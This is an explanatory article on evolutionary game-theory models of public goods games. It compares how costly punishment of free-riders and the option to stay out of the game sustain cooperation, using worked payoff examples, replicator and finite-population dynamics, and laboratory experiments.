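# Punishing free-riders or leaving them: how sanctions and exit sustain cooperation in evolutionary models

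## The game, the two freedoms and how behaviour spreads

A public goods game models a joint enterprise, such as a collective hunt or a shared pasture, in which all participants receive an equal share of the proceeds whether or not they contributed. Free-riders, who contribute nothing, therefore earn more than the contributors in their group. Evolutionary game theory studies how such behaviour spreads or declines when people tend to copy whoever earns more. In the basic version of the game, people stop contributing and there are no proceeds left to share.

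Two of the remedies for free-riding that theorists have examined are letting members of a group fine free-riders at their own expense and letting members stay out of the enterprise and live on something else. The question is which of these freedoms, alone or together, keeps contributions going. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) presents the model that is the usual starting point. In it, surprisingly, punishment establishes itself more easily when people may decline to take part.

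### The public goods game

The model draws N people at random from a population of M and offers them a game together. Each participant contributes either an amount c or nothing. The total contributed is multiplied by a factor r, which is larger than 1 but smaller than N, and divided equally among all participants.

Suppose N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1. If all five contribute, the pool of 5 grows to 15, and each person receives 3, which leaves 2 after subtracting the cost. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0. If four contribute and one defects, the pool of 4 grows to 12 and each person receives 2.4. The defector keeps all of that, and each contributor is left with 1.4. Compared with everyone contributing, the defector gains 0.4 and each of the other four loses 0.6.

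A player who stops contributing gains 0.4 whatever the other four do, because a contributor gets back only the fraction r/N = 0.6 of what they put in and loses the remaining c(1 − r/N) = 0.4. The game is a social dilemma because each player does better by defecting, but all of them do worse if everyone defects than if everyone contributes.

*Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) describes a version of the game that experimenters run with real money. Six players have a dollar each, and the experimenter triples whatever they put into a common pool and divides it equally among all six. A dollar invested therefore returns 50 cents to the investor. Many players invest a good deal at first, but investments fall to zero within a few rounds.

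### Punishing and staying out

The 2007 model has four strategies. A cooperator contributes but does not punish. A defector takes part but contributes nothing. A punisher contributes and then fines each defector in the group β, paying γ per fine. A non-participant (a "loner" in much of the literature) stays out and receives a fixed income σ, the exit payoff.

The payoffs depend on who else is in the group. Let S be the number of people who take part, and n_C, n_D and n_P the numbers of cooperators, defectors and punishers among them. Each participant's share of the pool is rc(n_C + n_P)/S. The last column of the table gives an example for a group of two cooperators, one defector, one punisher and one non-participant, using values from the 2007 paper (β = 1, γ = 0.3 and σ = 1). Four people take part, three of them contribute, and each participant's share is 2.25.

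| Strategy | Payoff | In the example group |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | share − c | 1.25 |
| Defector | share − βn_P | 1.25 |
| Punisher | share − c − γn_D | 0.95 |
| Non-participant | σ | 1 |

The fine happens to equal the contribution that the defector saved, so the defector no longer earns more than the cooperators. The punisher earns the least, even less than the person who stayed out of the game. The cooperators contribute and benefit from the fine but leave the cost of punishment to others, which is called second-order free-riding. Nobody receives the fine, so each act of punishment reduces the group's total earnings by β + γ = 1.3.

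Every punisher adds to the fine on each defector, and every defector adds to each punisher's costs. If all five players take part, one punisher among four defectors ends up with −1.6 and each defector with −0.4. With four punishers and one defector, the defector ends up with −1.6 and each punisher with 1.1. Without defectors to fine, punishers earn the same as cooperators.

People who stay out of the game earn an income σ. Hauert and colleagues have in mind people who collect mushrooms instead of joining the hunt, or who grow potatoes on their own plot instead of handing it over to a commons. For staying out to be a real choice, they require 0 < σ < (r − 1)c, which in the example means between 0 and 2. If σ were zero or less, a person stuck in a group of defectors would gain nothing by leaving. If σ were 2 or more, a contributor would have no reason to join, because even in a group where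 everyone contributes, members would earn no more than they could alone. Between these limits, people earn the most in a fully cooperative group, less by staying out and the least in a group of defectors. With σ = 1, these incomes are 2, 1 and 0.

A game needs at least two participants, so a single volunteer receives σ instead. This rule corrects Fowler's 2005 model, in which a cooperator could play the public goods game alone. Hauert and colleagues objected that this removes the risk from contributing, which benefits the contributor only if enough others contribute too.

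"Leaving" also has a narrow sense in this model. As Hauert and colleagues stressed in the 2002 paper, players choose their strategies before the groups form and cannot adjust them to who else is in the group. A non-participant is therefore someone who habitually stays out, not someone who has left a particular cheat. Staying out makes the group smaller, which raises the return on a contribution, rc/S, where S is the number of participants. With only two participants, that return is 1.5, more than the cost of contributing.

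### How behaviour spreads

Which strategies survive depends on both the payoffs and the rule for how people change their behaviour. These models use imitation dynamics, meaning any rule by which people tend to copy those with higher payoffs. People in the models don't calculate the best strategy or look ahead.

The simplest version supposes an infinitely large population. From time to time a person compares themselves with someone picked at random and, if that other person earns more, adopts their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a population without limit, chance averages out and the result is the replicator equation:

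ẋᵢ = xᵢ(Pᵢ − P̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, ẋᵢ is the rate at which this share changes, Pᵢ is the strategy's average payoff and P̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. Strategies that earn more than the population average grow, those that earn less shrink, and a strategy that nobody uses stays at zero.

In the compulsory game, everyone must join and either cooperate or defect. When half the population cooperates, a defector meets on average two contributors among the other four players and earns 1.2, while a cooperator earns 0.8. The population average is 1.0, so the cooperators' share changes at a rate of 0.5 × (0.8 − 1.0) = −0.1 per unit of time. The gap between the two payoffs is always 0.4, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls by about a third in each unit of time. A population that starts with 99 per cent cooperators takes about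 23 units to fall to 1 per cent.

*Coevolutionary Dynamics* identifies several other copying rules that lead to the same equation, or a close variant of it, as the population grows. The equation leaves out chance, and when all four strategies are present, the outcome depends on the starting mixture and can change with small changes to the model. Hauert and colleagues therefore turned to finite populations.

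In their finite version, one player at a time picks someone to copy, and the probability of picking a given person rises linearly with that person's payoff. With a small probability μ, the exploration rate, the player instead switches to a random strategy regardless of its payoff. The papers mostly call this "mutation", though it need not be genetic. *The Emergence of Altruistic Punishment* (2007), a draft of the same paper by Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, gives the weight of a player with payoff P as 1 − s + sP, where s sets how strongly payoffs influence copying.

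In a compulsory game with 99 cooperators and one defector, the defector always plays with four contributors and earns 2.4. The cooperators average 1.98, since most of them are not in the defector's group. At the published value of s, 0.249, the defector's weight is 1.35 and the cooperators' average weight is 1.24, so people copy the defector only about 8 or 9 per cent more often than they copy any one cooperator. Early bad luck can easily wipe out this modest advantage. A strategy that began with one person reaches *fixation* when it spreads to the whole population. Hauert and colleagues calculate that the lone defector's strategy does so with probability 0.08. In the other 92 cases out of 100 it disappears, although it earned the higher payoff at the start.

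If two strategies earn the same, people keep copying each other, but payoffs don't favour either strategy. The strategies' shares rise and fall at random until one disappears, a process known as *neutral drift*. Everyone in a population of M is equally likely to be the person whose strategy all the others end up using, so a single newcomer reaches fixation with probability 1/M, or 0.01 in a population of 100. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) uses this neutral value as the benchmark for judging whether selection favours a newcomer.

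Cooperators and punishers earn the same when there are no defectors, so cooperators can replace punishers by chance alone. A single volunteer in a population of non-participants has nobody to play with and receives σ like everyone else, so the volunteer's strategy can survive for a while until a second participant joins.

Now suppose that exploration is rare. A population in which everyone uses the same strategy cannot change by copying. It has to wait for an explorer, whose strategy then either vanishes or takes over before the next explorer appears. The population therefore sits almost always in a state with a single strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* that the fixation probabilities are then enough to work out how much time it spends in each state. For two strategies A and B, with explorers of both kinds equally frequent, the share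 of time in state A is

ρ(B→A) / [ρ(B→A) + ρ(A→B)],

where ρ(A→B) is the probability that a single B-player takes over a population of A-players. Between cooperators and punishers both probabilities are 0.01, and each strategy gets half the time. Between cooperators and defectors the probability is 0.08 in one direction and less than one in a hundred thousand in the other, so the population consists of defectors practically all the time.

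Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009), state that exploration is rare enough for the approximation to hold when μM² ≪ 1, which for 100 people means an exploration rate far below one in 10,000. The simulations in the 2007 paper suggest that the approximation still works at rates around 1/M, or one in a hundred. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) still uses the method and also relies on its validity beyond the strict limit. But people probably explore more than that. Traulsen and colleagues point out that about 20 per cent of players cooperate in compulsory games without punishment, although defecting earns more, and they consider exploration rates above 10 per cent reasonable. Results for rare exploration therefore suit genetic inheritance better than people learning from one another.

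### Four cases and three measures of success

The two freedoms give four cases. Each allows a different set of strategies, which affects how to read the shares of time. If payoffs made no difference, every state in which all players use the same strategy would be equally likely, and drift alone would give contributors (cooperators and punishers together) the shares in the last column.

| Case | Game | Strategies | Contributors' share by drift alone |
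|---|---|---|---|
| Neither freedom | compulsory | cooperator, defector | 1/2 |
| Punishment only | compulsory | cooperator, defector, punisher | 2/3 |
| Exit only | voluntary | cooperator, defector, non-participant | 1/3 |
| Both freedoms | voluntary | all four | 1/2 |

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, object that the set of four strategies is biased. Two of the strategies contribute and only one defects, and only contributors can punish, although in experiments defectors sometimes punish cooperators. The objection does not invalidate the comparison, but a large share for contributors counts as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the share expected from drift alone.

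An arrangement can succeed in three ways. Cooperation may be able to start when it is rare, which in a finite population means that a single cooperator or punisher has a better than neutral chance of taking over from defectors or non-participants. It may last once it is common, so that other types fail to replace it or take a long time to do so. And it may leave people better off on average. When exploration is rare, the average payoff follows from the share of time the population spends in each state. In the running example, it is 2 times the contributors' share plus 1 times the non-participants' share, since a population of defectors earns nothing. If the average is below 1, people would have done better without the joint enterprise.

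An arrangement that does well on one measure may do badly on another. A population of punishers can hold off defectors, but a single punisher among defectors pays repeatedly to fine them and earns less than any of them. In the voluntary game without punishment, cooperation repeatedly recovers, but Hauert and colleagues found in 2002, using the replicator equation, that for r greater than 2 the long-run average payoff is exactly σ, the income everyone could have had by staying out of the game.

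## How many punishers it takes when nobody can leave

In a compulsory game, contributors can't get away from defectors, so fines are their only remedy. To deter a defector within a group, the fines must exceed what the defector gains by defecting. Because people copy whoever earns more, punishers must also earn more than defectors across the population, even after paying for the fines they impose. In the running example, one punisher in a group is enough to deter a defector, but punishers earn more than defectors only once they make up almost a third of the population.

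### Deterrence inside one group

Consider a player in a full group of N whose co-players include k punishers. By defecting, the player saves c(1 − r/N), the part of a contribution that doesn't come back to the contributor, and loses β to each punisher's fine. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

βk > c(1 − r/N).

With N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 0.4. If each punisher's fine is 1, one punisher is enough. If the fine is 0.15, three are needed, because two take only 0.30 from the defector and three take 0.45. If the fine is 0.1, all four co-players together take exactly the 0.4 that the defector saved, and below that no number of punishers is enough.

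In a larger group, a contributor loses more of each contribution, but more members can fine a defector. In a group of 20 with the same r, a contributor loses 0.85, and 19 punishers could deter defection with fines of 0.045 each.

The cost of punishing, γ, does not appear in this condition because it does not change how much a defector loses. But it strongly affects whether there will be any punishers.

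### The punisher threshold

Suppose that a share w of a very large population are punishers and everyone else defects. On average, a player's N − 1 co-players then include (N − 1)w punishers and (N − 1)(1 − w) defectors. Punishers and defectors benefit equally from what their co-players contribute, so that part of their income cancels out in the comparison. What remains is that a punisher loses c(1 − r/N) by contributing and pays γ for each defector in the group, while a defector pays β for each punisher. The punisher's advantage is

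P_P − P_D = β(N − 1)w − γ(N − 1)(1 − w) − c(1 − r/N).

It rises in a straight line as w increases and reaches zero at the punisher threshold:

w* = [c(1 − r/N) + γ(N − 1)] / [(N − 1)(β + γ)]

In the running example, with β = 1 and γ = 0.3, the share of punishers needed is (0.4 + 1.2) / (4 × 1.3), or about 31 per cent. The loss from punishing makes up three quarters of the numerator, and the loss from contributing makes up the other quarter.

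| Fine β | Punishing cost γ | Punisher threshold w* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 44% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 100% |

A fine of 0.15 is enough to deter a defector who faces three punishers, but punishers only earn more than defectors once they make up 89 per cent of the population. Even if punishing were free, punishers would need to make up 10 per cent of the population at a fine of 1, because they would still bear the cost of contributing.

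Punishers always do worse than defectors when they are rare. When w is close to zero, the punisher's advantage is −γ(N − 1) − c(1 − r/N), which is −1.6 in the example and doesn't depend on the fine. A lone punisher pays to fine every defector they meet, but hardly any defectors meet the punisher, so the average defector loses almost nothing. Raising the fine lowers the threshold, but never to zero.

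Punishers have the advantage once they are an established majority. A lone defector among them saves 0.4 but pays 4 in fines, and each punisher only rarely has to pay to impose one. Punishers resist rare defectors whenever β(N − 1) exceeds c(1 − r/N), which is the deterrence condition when all co-players punish.

In a finite population, punishers can reach the threshold by chance. Among 100 people, their number would have to grow from one to 32 before they earned more than defectors. Under the copying rule of the 2007 model, the probability that a single punisher takes over from 99 defectors is about one in a million. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew 2007) points out that this will happen eventually, but that most of the time there is no punishment and no cooperation.

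### Second-order free-riding

Defectors practically never replace an established population of punishers directly. Cooperators replace the punishers first.

They do so by neutral drift, because the two strategies earn the same when there is nobody to fine. Hauert and colleagues calculate that a successful takeover takes 99 periods on average.

For most of that time the population is still safe from defectors, and the loss of punishers has no visible effect. In a mixture of cooperators and punishers, a new defector saves 0.4 compared with a cooperator but loses β(N − 1)w in fines, so defecting is worthwhile only when punishers fall below 10 per cent of the population.

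Defectors who turn up earlier fail, but punishing them lowers the punishers' payoffs. If 5 per cent of the population defect, a punisher's payoff is 0.06 per game lower than that of a cooperator who doesn't punish. The difference is small, but it always favours these second-order free-riders.

Once only cooperators are left, a single defector is eight times as likely to take over as a single punisher. If explorers of both kinds are equally common, defectors therefore replace the cooperators eight times out of nine. Punishers then need another one-in-a-million takeover to return, which is why defectors dominate the simulated compulsory game.

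Punishers are at only a small disadvantage while defectors are rare, so a slight bias in their favour could offset it. Henrich and Boyd (2001) propose that conformity supplies this bias. If people tend to copy common behaviour as well as successful behaviour, a punishing majority can sustain itself. Hauert and colleagues point out that this explains how the norm lasts but not how it starts.

Too much conformity can also reduce contributions. In *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated neighbours on a grid playing a two-person game with punishment. Some players followed the local majority, and the others learned from their own past payoffs. Contributions peaked when about 40 per cent of the players were conformists and were lowest at about 80 per cent, when punishers clustered together and no longer reached the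 defectors.

### Fining people who do not punish

Punishers could also fine cooperators for failing to punish. Boyd and Richerson examined this in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). In the running example, if a group has three punishers, one cooperator and one defector, and the punishers fine only the defector, the cooperator earns 1.4 and each punisher 1.1. If they also fine the cooperator at the same rate, the cooperator ends up with −1.6 and each punisher with 0.8. Cooperators who leave punishment to others now do worse than punishers, and the norm is stable once most people follow it.

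The words "or anything else" in the title refer to a difficulty, which is that the argument does not depend on contributions being useful. If four co-players each fined a person 1 for not wearing a hat, people would wear hats as long as doing so cost less than 4. Punishment of this kind can sustain a pointless or harmful norm as well as a useful one, and it does not help the first punisher.

Punishing non-punishers also requires people to notice who fails to punish. In the version that Hauert and colleagues tested, cooperators can be identified as non-punishers only if their group includes a defector whom they don't fine. Fining them in that case makes surprisingly little difference. When exploration is rare, punishers, cooperators and defectors are seldom present together, so cooperators replace punishers when there is no defector to expose them. In 2007 Hauert and colleagues also noted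 that there seemed to be no experimental evidence of people punishing non-punishers.

### When a fine repays the punisher

In the model so far, a fine makes defectors poorer but does not lead them to contribute. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, call this "fitness reduction" and contrast it with "labor recruitment", in which people who have paid a fine start contributing to avoid another. If the group stays together, the punisher gets a share of those later contributions.

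Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper also contains a model of this kind, which Krasnow and colleagues summarise. Punishment dies out if punishers lose more by punishing than they themselves gain from it. If they gain more than they lose, punishers increase when rare, but once they are common, cooperators do better by leaving the punishing to them. The population settles into a mixture of punishers, cooperators and free-riders. Henrich and Boyd describe the punishers' share in such a mixture as modest.

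Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, works out when the return exceeds the cost. Roberts assumes that defectors keep a tally and contribute whenever their losses from fines exceed what contributing has cost them so far. A fine β then brings about β / [c(1 − r/N)] additional contributions, each of which gives the punisher rc/N. In the terms used here, punishing pays if

γ < βr / (N − r).

In the running example, a fine of 1 leads to 2.5 further contributions, each worth 0.6 to the punisher. The punisher gives up 0.3 to impose the fine and gets back 1.5. A lone punisher, who lost 1.6 relative to the defectors in the one-off game, can now come out ahead. The condition assumes that enough rounds remain for the extra contributions and that people are not already contributing as much as they can.

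Roberts tested the condition in simulations with groups of three that played 20 rounds. Contributing and punishing were separate traits, so defectors could punish too, and at the start nobody contributed or punished. Without punishment, cooperation stayed at 0.9 per cent. Adding punishers raised it only to 1.3 per cent when defectors ignored the fines. The table shows the results when defectors responded to the fines, with each cell giving the punisher's calculated return per unit spent, followed by the level of cooperation.

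| Multiplier r | Fine of 1 per unit spent | Fine of 2 | Fine of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5; 0.1% | 1; 0.2% | 1.5; 96% |
| 1.5 | 1; 1% | 2; 93% | 3; 95% |
| 2 | 2; 81% | 4; 93% | 6; 94% |

The switch comes where the return rises above 1, as Roberts predicted. The top row also shows that a high level of cooperation can be a poor measure of how well people are doing. With r = 1, a contribution gives the whole group no more than the contributor gives up. A group in which everyone contributes is therefore no better off than one in which nobody does, and it also loses whatever it uses for punishment. Almost everyone contributes anyway, because each punisher gains from making the others contribute.

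The result requires repetition. Cooperation reached 12 per cent with a single round and 93.5 per cent with four.

In this model, second-order free-riding limits the number of punishers but does not eliminate them. If one fine is enough to make a defector contribute, a second punisher loses payoff without changing the defector's behaviour, so the best response to a punisher is not to punish. For r = 1.5 and a fine of 3, Roberts's approximate formula gives punishers a share of two thirds, but their share in the simulation was 42 per cent.

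The condition is harder to meet in large groups, because the punisher gets a smaller share of each recovered contribution. Rearranged, it requires the multiplier r to exceed Nγ/(β + γ). If the cost γ is 1 and the fine β is 3, r has to be above 2 in a group of eight and above 5 in a group of 20. With the running example's r = 3, β = 1 and γ = 0.3, the condition holds in groups of up to 12.

Krasnow and colleagues obtained cooperation in larger groups by letting the willingness to punish vary from 0 to 100 per cent, so that members could share the punishing without coordinating it. In their simulations, people who had been fined contributed from then on whenever their punisher was present. In one run with groups of five, members came to punish about 20 per cent of the free-riding they saw. This gave a free-rider a 59 per cent chance of at least one fine, and the tendency to contribute without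 prior punishment rose to around 90 per cent. In groups of 20, punishing about 10 per cent of free-riding supported a cooperation rate of 90 per cent or more. When the simulated people couldn't remember who had fined them, punishment almost disappeared.

Punishers had little to do in the runs just described, however, because a contribution of 1 gave every member 0.8, including the contributor, who therefore lost only 0.2. In a group of 20, this amounts to a multiplier of 16. Cooperation is much harder to sustain if the multiplier stays at 3 as the group grows.

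### Punishers who wait for one another

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, model groups of 18 with multipliers of 2 and 4. In their main example, a lone punisher loses as much by imposing a fine as the defector loses from it. Under Roberts's condition, the multiplier would then have to be above 9. They solve this by having punishers do nothing until there are enough of them.

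When a group forms, each punisher gives up some payoff to signal that it is willing to punish. If at least τ others signal too, the punishers contribute and fine everyone who doesn't. Otherwise they defect and avoid the losses that come with punishing. Non-punishers don't signal and begin by defecting, but after a fine they contribute for as long as defectors can expect punishment. The group stays together for 25 rounds on average, and in a tenth of cases people defect even when defecting leaves them worse off.

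Punishers also lose less when others join in. A contributor gives up c, and a punished defector loses 1.5c in total, however many people punish. A lone punisher also loses 1.5c per defector, but four punishers lose about 0.09c each, or 0.375c together. Someone who punished 17 defectors alone in the first round would lose 25.5c. With a multiplier of 2, even full cooperation would gain them only about 25c over all 25 rounds.

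Punishers gain an advantage only in groups with exactly τ + 1 of them, because any punisher who stops there ends the cooperation and loses their own share of its benefits. In groups with fewer punishers, they lose fitness by signaling and get nothing in return, while in groups with more, any one of them could stop punishing and still benefit from the cooperation.

This also changes second-order free-riding. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles added people who never punish but contribute when enough others signal. These people displaced the non-punishers, while the share of punishers stayed roughly the same. In the one-off game, by contrast, cooperators could replace punishers while defectors were absent, and nobody's income fell until the defectors came back.

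Waiting is not enough for punishers to spread when they are rare. In randomly formed groups, a rare punisher is usually the only one in its group, so signalling lowers its payoff and it falls behind. With a multiplier of 2, no stable mixture contains punishers if τ is below 3, and for higher values of τ punishers must exceed a minimum share before they can spread.

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles then assumed that group members are slightly related, with a relatedness of 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. Punishers then end up in the same group more often than they would by chance. They spread even when rare if the multiplier is 4 and τ is between 1 and 3, but still do not if the multiplier is 2. At τ = 3, which requires four punishers out of 18, a group achieves about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would bring.

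Only four of the 18 have to agree to punish, and the other 14 contribute because they would otherwise pay a fine. Roberts overlooks this when he objects that if everyone can agree to punish, everyone could simply agree to cooperate. A more serious problem is that defectors might organise too. Coordinated punishment then loses its advantage, according to *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014).

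The result also depends on the savings from punishing together. If the total cost of imposing a fine stayed the same however many people shared it, punishers would have to be much more common before their strategy became stable. The signal also has to lower the sender's payoff enough to deter liars, who would signal along with the punishers and then leave the punishing to them.

### Fehr and Gächter's experiments

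Experiments show whether people punish and how others respond. For *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) recruited 112 students in Zurich and put them in groups of four. In every round, each student received 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every group member, a multiplier of 1.6.

All participants played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group for all ten rounds of a condition ("partners"), while others were randomly regrouped each round ("strangers"). In the rounds with punishment, participants saw what the others had contributed and could give them punishment points, each of which removed 10 per cent of the recipient's income from that round. Giving someone one point cost the punisher 1 token, and giving the same person ten points cost 30.

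| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final round with punishment, 82.5 per cent of partners contributed everything they had, whereas without punishment 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing.

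The punishment was easily severe enough to deter free-riding. Suppose the other three members contribute 15 tokens each. Someone who matches them ends up with 29 tokens, and someone who contributes nothing ends up with 38. Three punishment points, one from each of the others, remove 11.4 tokens, which is more than the 9 gained by free-riding. Partners who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average.

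Among punished partners who had contributed less than the full amount, 89 per cent raised their contribution in the next round, on average by 4.6 tokens. An increase of that size gives every other member 1.8 tokens, more than one punishment point costs. This supports the assumption of Roberts and of Boyd, Gintis and Bowles that defectors respond to fines.

But the strangers punished too, although they had almost no chance of meeting the same group again and so could not expect to profit. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter again changed the groups between rounds and let participants pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. People again punished free-riders and contributions rose, though Roberts notes that punishment lowered both individual and group earnings. Guala (2010) calls responses that profit the person who makes them "weak reciprocity". The strangers' punishment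 was not weak reciprocity within the experiment, but Roberts argues that people may bring to the laboratory a disposition that benefits them in repeated dealings elsewhere.

In the 2000 experiment, punishment made groups poorer at first. Average earnings were higher with punishment than without it from the fourth round on among partners, but only in the last two rounds among strangers. By the final round the gain was about 20 per cent for partners and 10 per cent for strangers. Nikiforakis repeated the design but let the targets of punishment punish back, and contributions fell towards zero about as fast as they did without any punishment.

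The experiments don't test whether punishers can spread when rare, because enough participants were willing to punish from the start. They also don't test whether second-order free-riding gradually reduces the number of punishers. Fehr and Gächter told participants what the others had contributed and how much punishment they themselves had received, but not who had punished whom. Participants therefore couldn't find out that those who contributed but left the punishing to others were earning more, so they couldn't copy them for their higher earnings.

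## What exit achieves when nobody can punish

In a compulsory game, a lone punisher among defectors achieves nothing and lowers their own payoff. When people can leave, anyone who earns less in the game than the exit payoff σ gains by staying out, even if nobody else does and they don't know who defected. Exit encourages contributions indirectly by making the remaining groups smaller. In a small enough group, a contributor gets back more from their own contribution than they put in, so contributions recover each time they collapse. In the long run, though, people earn no more than they would have without the joint enterprise.

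### The cycle

Hauert and colleagues described the cycle in 2002 for a population of cooperators, defectors and non-participants. In the running example (N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and σ = 1), defectors spread among cooperators as they do in the compulsory game, and participants' earnings fall towards zero. Non-participants still earn 1, so people begin to copy them instead.

Once most people stay out, the few who join usually play in pairs. In a pair, players get back more from their own contribution than they put in, so cooperators increase relative to defectors. Two cooperators earn 2 each, twice as much as a non-participant, so people rejoin the game. The groups then grow until players again get back less from their own contribution than they put in, and defectors spread.

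*Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) shows which way the population moves from any mixture of the three strategies. Whether people join depends on what share of participants contribute. Each contribution creates a net gain of r − 1 for the group, so if a fraction f of participants contribute, participants earn (r − 1)f on average. Joining is better than staying out when this exceeds σ, the payoff for staying out. In the example, that happens when more than half of participants contribute. Whether participants contribute depends on how many people stay out, because that determines the size of the groups. In the example, contributing becomes better than free-riding when about 46 per cent of people stay out.

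| People who stay out | Participants who contribute | Contributing among participants | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 46% | over half | declines | grows |
| under 46% | under half | declines | declines |
| over 46% | under half | recovers | declines |
| over 46% | over half | recovers | grows |

The population passes through the four rows in order and then starts again at the top. It stands still only if exactly 46 per cent stay out and the rest are split equally between cooperators and defectors, at 27 per cent each. From any other mixture of all three strategies, it circles this point and returns to where it started. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) points out that no mixture attracts the population. A disturbance moves it to a wider or narrower orbit, where it stays until disturbed again.

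On a wide orbit, people spend most of their time outside the game. When only 1 per cent of the population is willing to join, a volunteer finds at least one partner in about 4 per cent of cases and otherwise receives σ, the same payoff as those who stay out. Payoffs therefore hardly differ, so the recovery is very slow.

### How many people have to stay out

In a group of S participants, a player gains 1 − r/S by defecting instead of contributing. In the example, where r = 3, a defector gains 0.4 in a group of five but loses 0.5 in a pair.

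If a share z of the population stays out, chance determines how many co-players join a particular game. Averaging over all possible group sizes gives the defector's advantage over a cooperator, for c = 1:

P_D − P_C = 1 + (r − 1)z^(N−1) − (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z)

The 1 is the contribution that the defector saves, and the last term is the average amount a contributor gets back from their own contribution. This average includes the cases in which nobody else joins, which have probability z^(N−1). The middle term removes these cases, because a single volunteer doesn't play. Neither the exit payoff nor the mix of cooperators and defectors appears in the formula.

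The table shows the calculation for N = 5 and r = 3. The last three columns give the probability that a willing participant ends up in a group of each size.

| Participants in the group | Gain from defecting | 25% stay out | 46% stay out | 75% stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no game) | 0 | under 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 5% | 21% | 42% |
| 3 | 0 | 21% | 37% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 42% | 29% | 5% |
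| 5 | 0.4 | 32% | 8% | under 1% |
| **Average gain** | | **0.21** | **0.00** | **−0.20** |

When 46 per cent of players stay out, contributors and defectors do equally well on average. Groups of four and five are still more common than pairs, but a defector loses more in a pair than they would gain in a larger group. If more than 46 per cent stay out, contributors do better on average. Hauert (2005), in *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, gives the rule of thumb that cooperators have the advantage once the typical group is smaller than r.

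If ten people were offered each game instead of five, about 76 per cent would have to stay out before contributing earned more than free-riding. When more people receive the offer, a larger share must decline it to keep the groups small.

### How cooperators can lose in every group and still earn more

In a mixed group of any size, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators, but cooperators can still earn more on average across the whole population.

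Suppose that 100 cooperators and 100 defectors form pairs at random, with r = 3. On average there are 25 pairs of cooperators, 50 mixed pairs and 25 pairs of defectors. In each mixed pair, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator 0.5. But the 50 cooperators paired with each other earn 2 each, and the 50 defectors paired with each other earn nothing. Cooperators therefore average 1.25 and defectors 0.75.

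This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that has the same result in every group is reversed when the groups are combined. It can also occur in groups larger than r. Hauert and colleagues give an example with two groups of ten and r = 5. One has eight cooperators, who earn 3 each, and two defectors, who earn 4 each. The other has two cooperators, who earn nothing, and eight defectors, who earn 1 each. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in each group, but across both groups cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6.

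The reversal requires cooperators to be in groups with more contributions than defectors' groups. In random groups of ten, this difference is too small to offset the cost of contributing, and with r = 5 defectors would earn 0.5 more than cooperators on average. The difference is larger in small groups because a player's own contribution is a larger share of the total. In a pair, for example, a cooperator's own contribution ensures that at least half the members contribute.

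This also explains why lasting oscillations require r to be above 2. The smallest possible group is a pair, in which contributors get back r/2 for each unit they contribute. If r is 2 or less, they never get back more from their own contribution than they put in, so the share of participants who contribute keeps falling however many people stay out, and eventually nobody takes part. Cooperation can still return in short bursts, because a few cooperators among non-participants earn r − 1 when they meet, which is more than σ. Defectors then exploit them, and the population returns to staying out.

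### No gain over staying out

For r above 2, all three strategies earn σ on average over a full cycle. Each strategy returns to its original share by the end of the cycle, so under the replicator equation its gains and losses relative to the population average must cancel out. The three strategies therefore have the same average payoff, which must be σ because non-participants always earn σ.

In the example this is 1 per game, which is better than the compulsory game but only half of what a population of cooperators would earn. The title of the 2002 paper refers to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in whose country one has to keep running to stay in the same place. (The result holds for an infinite population, not necessarily for a finite one.)

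Making the enterprise more productive raises neither the share of cooperators nor average income. If r rises from 3 to 4, joining is worthwhile once a third of the participants contribute, rather than half. At the resting point, the share of people who stay out falls from 46 to 20 per cent, and the share of defectors rises from 27 to 53 per cent. The share of cooperators remains at about 27 per cent, and average income is still 1.

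Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004) point out in *The Dynamics of Public Goods* that a higher exit payoff increases contributions. With an exit payoff of σ = 1.5, people join only if three quarters of the participants contribute. At the resting point, 46 per cent still stay out, but 40 per cent now cooperate and 13 per cent defect. Average income rises to 1.5, but only because people now earn that much on their own. Khatun, Shen and Tanimoto (2024), in *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation*, found that for N = 5 and r = 3 cooperation survived only when the exit payoff was positive.

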